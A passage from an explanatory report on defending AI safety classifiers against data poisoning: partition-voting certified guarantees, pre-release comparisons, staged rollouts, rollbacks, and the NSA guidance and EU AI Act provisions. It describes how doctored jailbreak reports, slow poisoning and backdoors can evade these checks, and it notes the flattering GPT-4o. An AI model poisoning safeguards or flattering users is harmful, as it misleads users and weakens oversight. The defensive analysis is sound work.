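Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is stronger, on eight measures, than the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 additional notes. When both the rule and X's system accepted a note, the rule published it a median of 0.9 hours sooner. The rule guarantees that one more hostile rating wouldn't have blocked a published note, but it offers no similar guarantee against false support.

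### Fifty models and a vote

Most of these defences work only if the developer correctly guesses how attackers will behave. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. The developer assigns each training example to one of k separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example, and trains one classifier on each part. All k classifiers then vote on how to classify each new input.

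Each added or removed example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Changing a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. The result is therefore safe against any combination of additions and removals up to

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ is the winner's number of votes and n₂ is the runner-up's. The brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. With more than two possible answers, the developer calculates this against each losing answer and uses the smallest result.

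Suppose a developer trains 50 classifiers to recognise jailbreaks. For one message, 35 vote "unsafe" and 15 vote "safe", and ties count as unsafe. Then ρ is (35 − 15)/2, or 10. An attacker who adds ten poisoned examples can at worst produce a 25–25 tie, and the system still blocks the message. If ties counted as safe, the guarantee would cover only nine. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the result against more than 25 changes.

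The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier is trained on only a fiftieth of the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, the vote of 50 classifiers was right 70% of the time. For half the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay so if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 classifiers, accuracy fell to 56%, and the guarantee for half the images covered only five changes. The weaker classifiers disagreed too often to produce large majorities.

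The method works much better when the attacker can change only labels. All the classifiers can then learn from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 1,000 classifiers, the system was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, and for half the test images it could withstand 392 false labels in the training data. This would suit a shared dataset with trustworthy texts but labels that may be false.

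*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the guarantee by reusing each example in several classifiers. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if planting them requires poisoning the training data. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting systems like this can already come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, so there may not be much room for further improvement.

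With this method, a developer who retrains on reported jailbreaks has to choose between limiting poison and learning from new reports. Suppose the developer has five reports of a new jailbreak, one of them doctored, and generates 200 variants of each. If the developer spreads the variants over 50 classifiers, poison from the doctored report will reach nearly all of them, and a guarantee that covers at most 25 changed examples won't help. If the developer instead keeps each report's variants together, the doctored report can change only one vote. But at most five classifiers will then learn about the new jailbreak, and the other 45 can outvote them, just as they could outvote five classifiers trained on doctored reports.

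### Checks before release

A developer can also look for damage after training a new system but before anyone relies on it. Bursztein recommends running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic without letting the new one block anything. A poisoned classifier that flags one rare subject barely changes the number of messages that would be blocked, perhaps from 500 in a million to 598. But if staff read the messages on which the two classifiers disagree, they will find 98 about the same subject.

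Honest retraining would also change some verdicts, so staff would need to group the disagreements by subject, perhaps with help from a language model. They would also have to look at users' conversations, which would reduce their privacy somewhat. The comparison won't find a backdoor if nobody sends the attacker's chosen phrase during the test. It can also miss slow poisoning if each version is only slightly worse than the last. Also comparing every new version with a much older one would help.

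Bursztein's other pre-release check is a reference test set, a private collection of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly. The set can miss errors on rare subjects. A random sample of 2,000 messages, for example, would probably contain nothing about a subject that comes up once in 10,000. Five questions on each of 1,000 subjects would be far more likely to expose a classifier that blocks almost everything about one of them, but somebody has to write and check those 5,000 questions, keep them secret and separate from the training data, and update them.

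Strict tests can also delay an urgent fix. If a new classifier stops a dangerous jailbreak but wrongly flags three harmless reference questions, the developer has to decide whether to release it anyway.

Bursztein also advises operators to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before letting it trigger a penalty. If 500 people report a chatbot's answer as dangerous, the company should investigate before teaching its classifier to block similar answers. This would have limited the effect of the mass complaints in Vietnam and the forged complaints against Tor. This defence works only if the other signals are independent, and a genuinely dangerous answer stays available during the checks.

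Bursztein's recommendations come from experience at Google, and he does not report how many attacks each one stopped. They are still among the more practical defences, because a developer can use them without knowing how the attacker works.

### Limiting the damage afterwards

Some poison will probably pass every check. A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can hurt by giving the new version to a small group of users first. It works well against obvious faults but badly against rare ones. If a chatbot gets ten million messages a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, a subject that comes up once in 10,000 messages will appear there about ten times a day, and the few users affected may not complain. Users can also like a harmful change, as they did in OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o.

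Operators can use regular audits to look for problems that users don't report. The joint guidance from the NSA recommends auditing training data and monitoring a system's inputs and outputs. It suggests that slow changes are more likely to reflect ordinary shifts in the data, while sudden, dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attacker. That may be a reasonable first guess, but an attacker can poison data slowly, and a classifier retrained on a new jailbreak is supposed to change suddenly.

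Bursztein recommends that developers set up controls to delay or halt processing while staff investigate a problem, and decide in advance whom to call. Restoring an earlier version of a model can be fairly quick. OpenAI took about 24 hours with GPT-4o.

Rolling back a model doesn't remove the poison from the training data, so the next version may learn it again. The old version may be poisoned too if the attack began earlier than anyone realised. Records of the data's origin help with both problems by showing when the bad data arrived and what else came from the same source. A rollback also undoes good changes. If the developer withdraws a classifier that wrongly blocks legal questions, the jailbreak it was built to stop may work again.

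### What governments ask for

The May 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners is not legally binding and mainly addresses organisations that use AI in their daily work. Several of its recommendations apply directly to pooled signals. It calls for testing and validation every time new data or user feedback enters a model, and for protecting that feedback as carefully as other training data. It also recommends that organisations sign the original data used for training on human feedback, and that whoever revises the data sign each revision.

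The guidance also recommends looking for anomalies before training, combining several models so that poison affects only some of them, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. But a supplier can truthfully certify a dataset whose poison nobody has found.

The guidance advises adding clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, but extra clean text did little to weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues later planted. The guidance also says that it is currently impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering the huge datasets behind general-purpose models.

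Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to have technical measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If these systems keep learning after release, their developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The Act's duties take effect in stages.

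An ordinary chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system under the Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including testing models adversarially, reducing systemic risks and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 doesn't mention data poisoning by name. Neither Article 55 nor Article 15 limits how many ratings a developer can accept from one account, or sets how many people must report a jailbreak before a classifier is trained on it.
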